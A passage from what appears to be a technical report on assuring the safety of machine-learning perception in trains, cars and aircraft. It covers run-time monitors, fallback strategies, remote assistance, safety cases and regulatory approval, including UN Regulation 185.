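|---|---|---|
| RailSem19 | 8,500 images | Varied scenes from 530 videos, with few objects marked in each |
| OSDaR23 | 1,534 time steps in 45 sequences | Camera, infrared, lidar and radar data, with 20 types of object |
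| OSDaR26 | 15,646 time steps | Similar data, with more and longer sequences |
| RailGoerl24 | 12,205 images | Staged dangers involving people and bicycles, all at one site |
| FRSign | 105,352 images | French signals, with many nearly identical images |
| RAIL-BENCH | 2,500 images, plus 740 for vegetation | Images chosen for variety, with a public scoreboard |

By comparison, nuScenes has about 40,000 annotated time steps from cars. OSDaR23 and OSDaR26 are especially useful for studying redundancy because they contain simultaneous recordings from several types of sensor, so researchers can count how often the sensors miss the same object. But their roughly 17,000 time steps, many from the same sequences, are far too few to show that joint misses are as rare as the freight design requires.

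On RAIL-BENCH, the best detector scored 71 out of 100 for finding people after training on railway images and 55 after training only on general photographs, so railway images help even with ordinary objects. It scored only 15 for bicycles. The score combines misses and false alarms, so it is not a miss rate, but it gives no reason to expect single detectors to reach one miss in 1,000 soon.

### Open-line trials in 2026

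Fully driverless trains already run outside metros. Rio Tinto has operated unmanned ore trains on a 1,500 km network in Australia since 2019, after ten years of work. Haxthausen and colleagues regard busy lines through towns and countryside, where trains meet far more people and vehicles, as the next challenge. At the start of 2025, Zeller described driverless operation on such lines as still at the research stage, with no product available.

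None of the trials since then provides evidence about finding a person more than a kilometre ahead at 160 km/h. The Czech railcar EDITA ran slowly enough to stop in about 200 m, the Dutch train was only parking itself, and the French railway's earlier experiments ran at up to 25 km/h under a driver's supervision. Siemens' Mireo train still needs approval, and Copenhagen's driverless trains are not yet running.

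Zeller and Schnitzer suggest collecting such evidence by running the detector in "shadow mode" on ordinary trains, where it records its detections while a human drives. By the zero-failure rule, 300 obstacles without a miss would show that the detector misses fewer than 1%. But if a train meets an obstacle only once in 100,000 hours, collecting 300 would take 30 million hours, or six years for a fleet of 1,000 trains each running 5,000 hours a year. Rarer obstacles make a 1% miss rate easier to justify, but demonstrating that rate on real encounters then takes longer.

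## Monitors, fallbacks and remote help during operation

None of the rail projects could show that a learned detector is safe enough by itself. Engineers can instead let an unproven component run the vehicle and add a simpler, proven one that takes over before the situation becomes dangerous. They then need full proof only for the simpler component.

### A simple backup for a complex controller

Lui Sha, who pioneered the Simplex architecture, described it in 2001 as using simplicity to control complexity. A complex controller, which may be a neural network, normally runs the vehicle. A simple backup controller does less, but engineers can verify it. A switch repeatedly checks whether the backup could still keep the vehicle safe, and hands control to it just before that stops being possible.

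The broader term for this approach is run-time assurance, and the complex part being monitored can also be a person. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) describes a student F-16 pilot who passed out in a turn at nearly 9 g in May 2016. The jet fell from over 17,000 feet to below 8,000 in less than ten seconds. Its automatic ground-collision avoidance system then rolled the wings level, pulled up, and recovered less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

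In aviation, ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Behavior of Aircraft Systems* (2021), numbered F3269, sets out the architecture, mainly for uncrewed aircraft. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, explain two of its central rules:

- The monitor, the switch and the backup need the assurance level that the complex function's job would require. If the job calls for level A, all three must meet level A, but the complex function need not.
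- Wherever the complex function operates, there must be a monitor that can detect its misbehaviour and a backup that can keep the aircraft safe. If either is missing at some speed or altitude, the manufacturer must develop one or forbid flight there.

Manufacturers can then update the complex function after certification with few changes to the approval. Retraining a neural network invalidates old tests, but this matters much less when the main safety evidence concerns the backup. Hobbs and colleagues warn that manufacturers using run-time assurance still need some confidence in the complex controller.

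### Where the switch must act

A car travelling at 100 mph toward a wall two feet away has not hit anything yet, but no backup can stop it in time. The switch therefore has to act at the edge of the *recoverable* states, meaning those from which the backup can still prevent harm.

Suppose an uncrewed aircraft flies at 50 m/s straight towards a geofence, a boundary it must not cross. Its backup is a level turn at a 30° bank. The radius of such a turn is

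R = V² / (g tan φ) = 50² / (9.81 × 0.577) ≈ 441 m,

where V is the speed, g is gravity and φ is the bank angle. In still air, the aircraft gets one radius closer to the fence before it is flying parallel to it. A real switch needs more room:

| Reason | Distance |
|---|---|
| Turn in still air | 441 m |
| Drift during the turn, with a 10 m/s wind towards the fence | 148 m |
| One second between checks, at 60 m/s over the ground | 60 m |
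| Two seconds to roll into the bank | 120 m |
| Error in the measured position | 10 m |
| Total | 779 m |

The switch must therefore act at least 779 m from the fence. At 100 m/s, the turn radius alone would be about 1,770 m.

The simplest rule is to switch at a fixed distance from the fence. *Runtime Safety Assurance Using Reinforcement Learning* (2020) uses this rule as a baseline and treats the distance as a trade-off between safety and efficiency. If the fence encloses a square 2 km wide, a 779 m margin on every side leaves the complex controller less than 5% of the area. A better rule accounts for the aircraft's direction. An aircraft approaching at 30° to the fence needs only 59 m to turn in still air, because it doesn't have to turn as far.

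Finding an exact boundary is harder for more complicated vehicles. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) notes that fixed approximations of the recoverable region are quick to check but tend to be too cautious. Engineers can instead have the onboard computer simulate the backup manoeuvre from the current position and switch to it when the simulated manoeuvre only just succeeds. This requires accurate prediction, and errors grow with the length of the manoeuvre.

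*Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (Singletary, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) describes tests of a related system on a modified F-16 in September 2024. The system mixed the pilot's commands with those of a backup turn, giving the backup more weight as the jet approached a limit, rather than switching abruptly. The pilot tried to cross the geofence and failed each time. All 14 test points succeeded, although the g-force briefly exceeded its limit by fractions of a g, and the jet bobbed up and down near the altitude limits. The system's model of the aircraft ignored wind, which accounts for 178 m of the 779 m in the example above (148 m in the turn and 30 m in the three seconds before it). This omission would matter much more for a small aircraft than for a fighter jet.

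### Monitors for learned perception

The geofence switch can rely on a measured position. No comparable measurement reveals a pedestrian the detector has missed, so monitors check for indirect signs of trouble.

| What the monitor checks | A failure it misses |
|---|---|
| Whether the vehicle is inside its operational design domain (ODD) | A mistake in permitted conditions |
| Whether the input resembles the training data | A mistake on an ordinary-looking image |
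| Whether different sensors agree | A person whom every sensor misses |
| How uncertain the network's answer is | A person for whom the network gives no answer |

Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026), in *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, built a monitor that checks whether a runway detector is within its operational design domain (ODD), the conditions it was designed for. The aircraft must be between 0.08 and 3 nautical miles from the runway, no more than 4° to either side, and within set angles of roll, pitch and yaw. Engineers can verify rules this simple. But when the researchers added fog, blur and noise to test images, the monitor could not detect the change because the aircraft's recorded position stayed the same.

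Monitoring the weather as well would require a reliable way of measuring it. *Approaching Safety-Argumentation-by-Design* (2025) uses heavy snow as its example for automated trucks and suggests tracking how often the snowfall detector misses it.

**Inputs unlike the training data.** Dario and colleagues measure four properties of each image: brightness, saturation, the amount of edges, and entropy (roughly, how varied the pixels are). An image triggers an alarm if any property falls outside the range learned from the training images. If each range leaves out 1% of normal images, the four checks could reject up to 4% of them. At ten images a second, a 4% rejection rate would average one false alarm every 2.5 seconds. The checks could also miss an unfamiliar image whose four properties are within range, such as a canal that looks like a runway.

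Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati (2026), in *TRIM*, measured how well several monitors detect when a lidar detector has missed a road user. They used nuScenes recordings and counted misses in a corridor 50 m long and 11 m wide in front of the car. The detector missed at least one road user in 918 of 6,019 scans.

| What the monitor uses | Scans with a miss that it flagged | Good scans that it flagged | Good scans flagged if it must catch 95% of misses |
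|---|---|---|---|
| The detector's confidence | 98% | 99% | 96% |
| Distance from training scans that the detector handled correctly | 66% | 51% | 87% |
| Activity inside the network, one scan | 74% | 47% | 82% |
| Activity inside the network, four scans | 66% | 37% | 76% |

A monitor that flagged scans at random would have to flag 95% of good scans to catch 95% of misses, so confidence did slightly worse than chance. Yatbaz and colleagues suggest this is because scans with misses tend to contain more objects, and so more high scores. The best monitor, set to catch 95% of misses, would raise an alarm on 79% of all scans, too many for a car to brake at each one, and fewer than one alarm in five would be genuine. Catching only half the misses would still mean flagging 24% of good scans.

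The study was preliminary and used only simple summaries of the network's activity, so better monitors may be possible. It also counted every missed road user in the corridor, including some who were probably in no danger. Yatbaz and colleagues present their monitor as a warning signal that needs little computation and do not claim it can assure safety on its own.

**Disagreement between sensors.** If the camera reports a person and the radar does not, one of them is wrong, but *Adversarial Robustness of Camera-Radar Sensor Fusion for Autonomous Driving* (2026) points out that the disagreement does not always reveal which one. Braking whenever either sensor reports something would cause more unnecessary stops, as in the freight train design. Trusting the sensor that is usually better is also complicated. *Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) compared camera and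 lidar detectors on 0.4 million objects and found that the better sensor depended on the type of object, not its distance, and that lidar had no advantage for small objects nearby.

Comparing sensors also cannot reveal misses with a common cause, such as fog that hides a person from both the camera and the lidar.

Conformal prediction uses a network's past errors to calculate a margin of error. Engineers run the runway detector on, say, 999 images it did not train on, and sort the errors in the corner positions from smallest to largest. If the 990th is 3 pixels, the error on a new image from the same mix of conditions will exceed 3 pixels at most 1% of the time (1 − 990/1,000). Engineers can also divide each error by the network's own estimate of its uncertainty before sorting, so that the margin widens on images where that estimate is higher. The monitor then raises an alarm when the margin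 is too wide for a safe landing.

The 1% failure rate is an average over all conditions. If 2% of images are hazy, the margin could hold for only 60% of the hazy images and 99.8% of the rest, and still hold for 99% overall. The guarantee also fails if conditions change, which is when a monitor is most useful. If the network detects no runway, there are no corners to put a margin around.

### Checking an end-to-end driver

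These monitors are harder to apply to end-to-end driving models, which may not produce a list of objects to compare with the radar data. Some developers train their models to output objects and lanes too, but a model can detect a pedestrian correctly and still plan a path through them.

A common approach is to run a rule-based checker in parallel with the AI, using its own perception of the road. The checker might, for example, enforce the safe following distances defined by Responsibility-Sensitive Safety, or simply look for obstacles in the vehicle's path.

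Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, added an obstacle checker to TransFuser++, an end-to-end model. The checker groups lidar points into objects by geometry, without a neural network. It is guaranteed to detect any obstacle whose height y, at distance x, satisfies

y ≥ kx + b,

where k and b depend on the lidar and the algorithm. Suppose k is 0.01 and b is 0.2 m. The checker then detects a half-metre obstacle from 30 m. A car that reacts in 0.5 s and brakes at 6 m/s² can stop within that distance from up to about 16 m/s (36 mph), so the guarantee holds only below that speed.

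An earlier version braked for any nearby obstacle that the network had missed, even one in the next lane. The new version uses the network's estimate of the lane markings to determine which obstacles are in the car's lane. It brakes fully for those and only releases the throttle for obstacles beside the lane. The researchers made the network ignore a stationary obstacle and ran each test ten times in simulation.

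| System | Obstacle in the car's lane | Obstacle in the next lane |
|---|---|---|
| Network alone | 10 collisions | No collisions, 10 routes completed |
| With the earlier checker | No collisions, no routes completed | No collisions, 1 route completed |
| With the new checker | No collisions, no routes completed | No collisions, 7 routes completed |

Each run ended once the car had stopped, so the runs did not show whether it could have continued. In a separate test with a different planner, the checker sent the planner the obstacle's location, and the car completed 29 of 39 runs.

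The guarantee assumes that obstacles are stationary or moving away, that no sensor fails and that the lane estimate is correct. It would not cover a pedestrian stepping off a kerb, a hazard that is one of the main reasons to want a checker in a city.

The use of lane markings is also debatable, because safety standards normally keep unverified information out of the trusted layer. Bansal and colleagues reply that a car that misreads lane markings is unsafe anyway, and that lane detection is independent of obstacle detection. Yet in their test car the same network does both, so one fault could plausibly affect both. Their analysis shows that when both are wrong, the new checker is no safer than the earlier one and may be less safe.

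### What each vehicle can fall back to

A checker or monitor is only useful if the vehicle has something safe to do next.

| Vehicle | Usual fallback | When it is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Car | Pull over, or stop in the lane | On a freeway, on a railway crossing, or with a person under the car |
| Train | Brake to a stop | In a tunnel during a fire, or when the obstacle is too close |
| Aeroplane | Switch to a simpler controller, circle, then land | When the backup itself fails, or fuel runs out |
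| Ship | Slow down, hold position, anchor or drift | Near rocks or in a crowded strait |

Cars can start a fallback more easily than trains, aircraft or ships, but they may not end it in a safe place. A car braking gently from 30 m/s at 3 m/s² stops in ten seconds and then becomes an obstacle for the traffic behind. Driving on to the next exit avoids that but keeps a faulty system in traffic for longer. *From Safety-Driven Redundancy to Value-Driven Architecture* (2026) cites research showing that when and how a car stops both affect safety after a fault. A stopped train is safer than a stopped car because signalling keeps other trains away, but trains need much longer distances to stop.

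An aeroplane cannot stop in flight, so its backup must work until it lands. Hobbs and colleagues give circling as a safe state for fixed-wing aircraft, whereas aircraft that take off vertically can come to rest. A ship usually has more time. If it is drifting at one knot, it has two hours to get help when the shore is two nautical miles away, but about ten minutes when rocks are 300 m away.

### Remote help and the San Francisco power cut

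A robotaxi that has stopped safely may still need help to continue, so companies employ remote assistants who answer queries from the car, such as whether a junction is clear. The car still does the driving. Remote help is too slow for emergencies such as the Cruise collision, in which the car moved off before its remote staff had connected. An assistant can also give the wrong answer, as one did when a Waymo sent a query about a school bus.

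A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 affected up to 130,000 customers and put traffic lights out at major junctions. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) described videos of several Waymos stopped in the street with their hazard lights flashing.

Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) gives the company's explanation. The cars treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but sometimes request confirmation from a person. They crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day. So many requested confirmation at once that a backlog formed, and some of the delayed responses added to the congestion. Waymo had introduced the confirmations as a precaution when its fleet was small, and they had worked in smaller power cuts.

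A queue can grow quickly once requests exceed capacity. Suppose 40 assistants each need 30 seconds per request, so they can answer 80 a minute. At 20 requests a minute, nobody waits long, but at 120 the queue grows by 40 a minute, and after ten minutes a new request waits five minutes. Doubling the staff would solve this case, but a larger fleet or a wider power cut would bring the problem back.

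Waymo's explanation is plausible, but the company did not say in its post how many cars stopped or how long they waited. Smith also noticed in the images that some robotaxis were blocking others. Clearing such a jam may require moving particular cars first, which is hard if remote assistance treats each car separately.

Waymo paused the service, told its cars to pull over and park, and returned them to depots in waves. It also began giving the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross dark junctions more decisively. This should reduce questions, but it removes a human check, so Waymo needs good evidence that the cars judge these junctions correctly by themselves. The update would not necessarily help with other events that confuse many cars at once. CBS News lists traffic disruption during the city's Fourth of July fireworks among Waymo's problems.

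Koopman argued in Insurance Journal's *Waymo’s San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises* (2025) that regulators should now demand proof that robotaxis can handle an earthquake. An earthquake would be a harder test than the outage, because it could damage roads and mobile networks as well as traffic lights. A car that could not reach a remote assistant would have to get out of the way of fire engines without help.

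## Safety cases, audits and approval

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough, set out so that other people can check it. For example, nobody can stage an earthquake to test a robotaxi, so a company asked to show that its cars could handle one would have to combine simulations of damaged roads, track tests without a mobile signal and records of past power cuts, and then argue that together they are enough. Britain made safety cases compulsory for offshore oil platforms after the Piper Alpha fire killed 167 people in 1988, and its railways, nuclear industry and armed forces have used them too.

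### Claims, arguments and evidence

A safety case starts with a claim about the whole system. Engineers divide it into smaller claims until each is narrow enough to support with evidence, and write arguments to explain why the evidence supports each claim and why the small claims add up to the large one. They often draw the result as a tree. Here is one invented branch:

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
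| Top claim | The car is acceptably safe to carry passengers in this city, day and night, at up to 45 mph |
| Argument | Engineers have listed the hazards and reduced the risk from each to an acceptable level |
| Sub-claim | At night, the car fails to detect fewer than 1 in 1,000 pedestrians in its path by the time they are 43 m away |
| Reason for 43 m | At 45 mph, the car travels 10 m in a half-second reaction time and 33 m while braking at 6 m/s² |
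| Evidence | 3,000 independent night-time encounters with pedestrians, and no misses |
| Argument | By the zero-failure rule, the miss rate is below 3 / 3,000, or 0.1%, with 95% confidence |
| Doubt | Only 100 of the 3,000 encounters were on unlit streets |

Engineers call a doubt like this a defeater. For unlit streets alone, the evidence shows only that the miss rate is below 3%. The sub-claim could still be true, but it has lost most of its support. Missing ten of the 3,000 people would have been evidence that the sub-claim is false.

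The company could collect another 2,900 encounters on unlit streets, or it could keep its cars off those streets at night and narrow the top claim to match. Either way, it should record the doubt and the answer together so that later readers can see why the engineers were satisfied.

Dividing a claim into sub-claims also spreads the uncertainty across them. If the top claim depends on ten sub-claims and engineers are 99% sure of each, the chance that at least one is false could be as high as 10%. With a hundred sub-claims, that upper limit reaches 100%, so the calculation gives no assurance. Most safety cases leave out the probabilities, which makes it hard to tell how much a poorly supported sub-claim matters. The safe.trAIn project, for example, had no demonstrated solution for four of its 22 concerns.

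### UL 4600 and Waymo's release decisions

UL 4600, first published in 2020, is an American standard for the safety cases of autonomous products. Koopman led the writing. Much of the standard consists of lists of things engineers should consider, so that they do not overlook known problems. It sets no maximum crash rate or minimum test mileage, and leaves the choice of methods to the company. An independent assessor checks the safety case against the standard. The assessment can show that the company has addressed each topic, but a conforming safety case can still contain a wrong judgement.

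Waymo described how it makes a safety case in *Building a Credible Case for Safety* (2023), by Francesca Favarò and colleagues. The case's top claim is the "absence of unreasonable risk". The evidence covers hazards from the vehicle's hardware and software design, its driving behaviour, and the running of the service, including remote staff. Waymo also assesses how credible the case is by checking whether the arguments cover everything they should and whether the evidence is reliable.

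In *Determining Absence of Unreasonable Risk* (2025), Favarò and colleagues described how a company could decide whether to release new software. Their criteria include collision-avoidance tests, predicted crash risk, cybersecurity and how often the car holds up traffic.

Waymo has not published the full evidence behind each release, so outsiders can criticise its method but cannot check individual release decisions. For example, after Waymo's cars drove into a freeway construction zone in November 2026, nobody outside the company could tell whether its safety case had a weak claim about roadworks or none.

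Independent audits close only part of this gap. In 2025 TÜV SÜD, a German inspection company, audited Waymo's remote-assistance programme. Such an audit can check how a company trains and supervises its remote staff, but it does not assess how well the software drives. It also cannot anticipate every load on the system. That December, the San Francisco power cut led to more requests than Waymo's staff could answer promptly.

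### The two UN instruments

On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted UN Regulation 185 and Global Technical Regulation 26, which make safety cases central to the approval of automated cars. The two share most of their technical content but belong to different treaties. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains the difference.

| | UN Regulation 185 | Global Technical Regulation 26 |
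|---|---|---|
| Treaty | 1958 Agreement | 1998 Agreement |
| Parties include | EU, Japan, South Korea | United States, China, Canada |
| Legal force | Binding in countries that apply it | A template that each country may write into its own law |
| Who judges the safety case | The national type-approval authority, before sale | An assessor chosen by the country |
| Takes effect | Around 30 January 2027, unless too many countries object | When a country adopts it through its own rules |

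In June, UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that the rules were expected to enter into force in about a month. Regulation 185 will take longer, because the United Nations (2026) notified governments of it on 30 July and it counts as adopted unless more than a fifth of them object within six months.

Manufacturers have to satisfy four main requirements:

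- **Safety management.** They need an audited system for managing safety from design through to service, which also covers their suppliers.
- **Safety case.** They must show with claims, arguments and evidence that the car presents no unreasonable risk.
- **Testing.** They must use simulation, track tests and road tests, and show that each is credible.
- **Monitoring.** They must record data in the car and report on its safety in service.

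Audits and safety cases address different failures. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department or formal safety plan when its car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, and an audit of its management should easily have found that. The Cruise crash in San Francisco came from a missing requirement about moving after a collision, an omission that someone reading the safety case would have had to notice. According to the Alliance for Automotive Innovation (2026), which represents car manufacturers, the January 2026 draft of the global regulation required a car to stay where it was after a collision unless a road safety agent directed it otherwise. The Alliance objected that help may take a long time to arrive in some places.

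It also found gaps in how the draft would work. The draft required an independent review of the safety case, but did not specify the reviewer's qualifications or whether the reviewer could work for the manufacturer. The draft also did not specify how often management audits should take place, and it left each country to decide whether to run its own confirmatory tests. The Alliance argued that no government currently has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the draft called for. The concern is plausible, even though manufacturers have an interest in lighter reviews, because few engineers could find a subtle flaw in a driving network and companies compete to hire them.

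Countries that apply Regulation 185 recognise each other's approvals, so one weak authority could affect all of them. During drafting, Switzerland asked whether a paragraph on the competence of approval authorities also applied to countries that receive vehicles approved elsewhere. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the British delegate replied that it applied only to the authority granting the approval. Relying on that authority avoids repeating an expensive assessment in every country, but it also gives manufacturers a reason to apply where the assessment is least demanding.

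### Why there is no pass mark

The drafters rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on "strict test methods and pass/fail criteria", the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group explained in a session report (GlobalAutoRegs, *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft*, 2026). The overall standard is safety at least equal to that of a competent and careful human driver, with no numerical target.

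One reason is that regulators do not yet have a number they trust. The Alliance quotes NHTSA's statement that the necessary data, methods and metrics "do not yet exist". An earlier UN rule, Regulation 157 on automated lane keeping, shows what can go wrong with a precise definition. It includes two mathematical models of a competent and careful driver. In *Validation of human benchmark models for Automated Driving System approval* (2024), Olleja, Markkula and Bärgman ran both models through 38 real near-crashes in which another car had cut in. One model generally braked later than the real drivers and crashed in three cases where they had avoided a crash. The other braked much earlier than they did. Neither model closely matched the real drivers, and a manufacturer could pass or fail depending on which one was used for comparison.

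A fixed test would suit some vehicles better than others, because a motorway truck and a city robotaxi face different dangers. The International Transport Forum has also warned that manufacturers may tune their systems to a known set of scenarios.

Leaving out the number shifts the difficulty to the assessor. Proposed guidance summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* lets manufacturers choose how to apply the human standard, for example with a reference driver or a list of behaviours, as long as they explain their choice. It does not presume that any approach is better. A company could therefore pick the comparison most favourable to its car, and the assessor would have to recognise this. The guidance is due for a possible vote in March 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document* (2026), so Regulation 185 will probably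 take effect before the guidance is final.

Consumer Reports (2026) told NHTSA that a comparison with a hypothetical driver is insufficient without objective criteria. The Alliance, which represents manufacturers, also wants measurable, scenario-based criteria, but the two disagree about who should assess safety. Consumer Reports wants an independent assessment, because otherwise a safety case could become a "documentation exercise" in which the manufacturer alone decides that its car is safe enough. The Alliance wants manufacturers to keep certifying their own vehicles, with the regulator examining documents and acting on problems after release.

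End-to-end driving networks will make the assessor's job harder. In October 2026 Japan proposed that the UN group consider specific rules for them, citing their limited visibility, poor reproducibility and the difficulty of finding the cause of an accident (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). In the earlier example, a safety case for such a network may include a measurement of whether the car stopped, but no separate measurement of whether it detected the pedestrian.

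### Approval in the United States, Britain and the EU

American manufacturers certify their own vehicles against federal safety standards, and the government does not approve new models before sale. This works reasonably well for standards that specify a test, such as a braking distance. But the standards do not explicitly address fully driverless systems, as Ahsan, Al Hasan and colleagues (2026) point out in *National and State-Level Approaches to Automated Vehicle Certification*. A company can therefore certify that a car meets every applicable standard without having to prove that its software can drive.

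In the United States, Amazon's Zoox, which has no steering wheel or pedals, received a federal exemption in July 2026. Tesla's Cybercab, which also has neither, came under federal investigation in September 2026. An exemption excuses a manufacturer from particular standards, many of which assume a human driver, such as those on mirrors. Federal law ordinarily caps exemptions at 2,500 vehicles a year. Regulation 185 requires a company to submit a complete safety case to an approval authority, but neither an exemption nor an investigation does. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance and may include a chapter on safety cases, but the comment period is scheduled to run until 31 July 2027.

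States decide whether driverless cars may operate on their roads. Ahsan and colleagues compared ten jurisdictions as of January 2026 and found three main approaches:

| Approach | Examples | What a company needs |
|---|---|---|
| Basic legal compliance | Georgia, North Carolina | Registration, insurance and compliance with existing law |
| Self-certification with oversight | Arizona, Washington | Also a plan for dealing with the police, a declaration to the state, and reporting |
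| Permit | California, Texas, Pennsylvania, District of Columbia | Also official permission before operating |

Permit requirements also vary between US states. California issues separate permits for testing with a driver, testing without one, and commercial service, and a second agency must approve carrying passengers. Texas has required authorisation only since September 2025 and asks for much less detail. A state can also restrict a permit after issuing it, as California did when it barred Waymo from its freeways.

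Under Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024, a vehicle that passes type approval also needs government authorisation as able to drive itself "safely and legally", a step the UN system lacks. A regulator will then monitor its performance in service, and an independent body will be able to investigate incidents. The Act requires safety principles that aim to make automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers and roads safer overall.

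In June 2026, the Department for Transport's *Automated Vehicles* proposed setting the safety standard at the level of a careful and competent driver, not above it. The department argued that nobody has defined a higher standard and that demanding one would delay the safety benefits. The first argument applies almost equally to the standard it chose, since people in its own workshops often found "careful and competent" ambiguous. The second is stronger, because vehicles that met this standard would be safer than the average driver and should reduce deaths.

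The EU already has its own type-approval rules for fully automated vehicles. The 2022 regulation requires manufacturers to supplement performance tests with documents showing that the system is free of unreasonable risk throughout its life. The EU is likely to add Regulation 185 to its approval system, according to Inside Global Tech.

The EU AI Act applies only indirectly to cars, trains, aircraft and marine equipment. When the European Commission writes new rules under the laws for those sectors, it must take account of the Act's requirements for high-risk AI, including those on data, documentation and human oversight. Car manufacturers therefore do not need separate approval under the Act, and its requirements bind them only once added to the vehicle rules. EASA's proposed rules for aviation are an early example of this approach. The Act's provisions on high-risk AI in regulated products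 were originally due to apply from 2 August 2027, but EU lawmakers agreed in 2026 to postpone them to 2 August 2028.

### When a safety case becomes paperwork

In September 2006 a British military aircraft, Nimrod XV230, caught fire over Afghanistan soon after mid-air refuelling, killing all 14 people on board. Fuel had probably leaked and ignited on a very hot pipe. Between 2001 and 2005, the manufacturer BAE Systems and the Ministry of Defence had produced a safety case for the aircraft that should have identified this danger.

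Charles Haddon-Cave, the lawyer who led the official inquiry into the Nimrod fire, concluded in *The Nimrod Review* (2009) that the aircraft's safety case had become a paperwork exercise. BAE Systems had left about 40% of the hazards open and another 30% unclassified. The safety case rated the fire risk as tolerable in the part of the aircraft where the fire began. QinetiQ, the independent adviser, supported the work without reading BAE Systems' reports. According to Haddon-Cave, the people involved assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway because it had flown for 30 years. He recommended shorter documents called "risk cases", partly so that nobody would start by assuming that a system was safe.

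Nancy Leveson, who developed the STPA method for finding unsafe commands, made a broader criticism in *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (2011). People asked to show that a system is safe tend to look for evidence that it is and explain away the rest. A clearer diagram does not remove this confirmation bias. She argued that engineers should instead try to show how the system could be unsafe. In the pedestrian example, they would start by asking which pedestrians were missing from the data rather than counting the 3,000 successful detections.

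Supporters of safety cases have three main replies, each of which helps only under certain conditions.

An independent assessor has less reason than the manufacturer to want a system approved. But independence is worthless if the assessor does not read the evidence, as happened with the independent adviser on the Nimrod. An assessor whom the manufacturer pays and could replace also has a reason to agree with the manufacturer.

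Assurance 2.0, a method from Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby, has engineers systematically search for and record defeaters, or reasons to doubt the argument, as they build the safety case. *A Scalable Framework for Safety Assurance of Self-Driving Vehicles* (2025) applies the method to cars and describes how to update the safety case after analysing incidents in service. This answers part of Leveson's criticism, because somebody now has the job of attacking the argument. The method works less well if writing down a doubt is risky for the company. The Alliance warns that American courts could make manufacturers hand over their safety documents, and wants to prevent lawyers from using internal analyses as admissions. Without some protection, engineers may leave their most serious doubts out of the file, but too much protection could deprive injured people of evidence that the company knew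 about the danger.

Companies can also tie claims to measurements, which UL 4600 calls safety performance indicators. For the pedestrian claim, one indicator would be the share of people on unlit streets whom the car first detected at less than 43 m. If that share rose above one in 1,000, the claim would be in doubt even if nobody had been hit. Indicators are useful only if they predict danger. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the European Commission tested several on recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes. The best, based on the distance to the vehicle ahead, scored 0.883, which means it would rate a random crash as more dangerous than a random stretch of normal driving about 88% of the time. That is good for such a simple measure, but it would not have warned anyone about cars driving through a construction zone.

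### Do assessors find the flaws?

Experiments could show whether any of these replies works. Researchers could plant known flaws in a safety case, give it to qualified assessors, and count how many they find. Few such experiments have been published, which is a serious gap because Regulation 185 depends so heavily on assessors. *A Taxonomy of Fallacies in System Safety Arguments* (2006), by William Greenwell, John Knight and colleagues, found faulty reasoning in real, published safety cases, such as conclusions that went further than the evidence.

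An experiment that tests assessors with planted flaws would need a fair number of them. If assessors found all ten planted flaws, the result would show with 95% confidence only that they miss fewer than about 26% of similar flaws. With 30 flaws and no misses, the limit would be about 10%. The planted flaws would also have to be as subtle as real ones. Noticing that the tests covered only lit streets, for example, takes more thought than spotting a missing signature.

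Regulators could estimate how many flaws assessors miss, even without planting any, by giving the same safety case to two assessors who do not confer. Suppose one finds 12 flaws, the other finds 10, and six are on both lists. The second assessor found six of the first one's 12, which suggests that she finds about half of all flaws, so her 10 would be half of a total of about 20. Together they found 16, so about four probably remain. If both tend to notice the same obvious mistakes, the true number is higher. Two detectors that both miss people in fog pose the same problem, and here too it would help to choose assessors with different training, such as a perception engineer and an accident investigator.

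## After release: monitoring, recalls and checking that a fix works

Assessors judge the software version that exists when they read the safety case. A few weeks later, the cars may be running a different version on streets with new roadworks. Waymo retrains its models continuously and can update its whole fleet in about two weeks, so some of the evidence behind a release soon goes out of date. An update that fixes one fault can also cause another or bring back an old one.

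### Testing a changed system

Engineers usually begin with a regression suite, a set of scenarios that earlier versions passed. When a fault turns up on the road, they add the scenario to the suite to catch the fault if it returns in a later version. The suite cannot include situations nobody has recorded. It can also miss faults in the situations it does include, since a test that ends once the car has stopped for a school bus would not show whether the car stays stopped.

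In shadow running, the new version receives live sensor data in cars that the old version is driving, and engineers look at the moments when it would have acted differently. Like any open-loop test, this can show that the new version would have pulled away from a bus, but not what would have happened next. Most disagreements are harmless, and a large fleet can produce far more of them than engineers can review.

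The company then installs the new version in a few cars, watches them, and extends it to the rest in steps. This staged rollout protects well against faults that show up every day, but not against rare ones. In autumn 2025 a fault in Waymo's software led to 12 traffic citations in 51 days, or about 1.6 a week across the fleet. If Waymo had tried that version in 5% of its cars for a week, it would have expected 0.08 citations and had a 92% chance of seeing none.

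### When a change needs new approval

Regulators mostly use the type of change to decide how it must be checked. In European aviation, a "major" design change needs the regulator's approval, while approved companies can sign off minor ones themselves. European railways must bring in an independent assessor for a change they judge to be significant. UN Regulation 156 requires car manufacturers to run an audited system for managing software updates, and an update that affects approved characteristics needs an extended or new approval.

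In the United States, nobody approves updates to driving software in advance. A company that finds a safety defect must notify NHTSA and recall the vehicles. For a robotaxi fleet, the recall is often a software update that the company has already installed.

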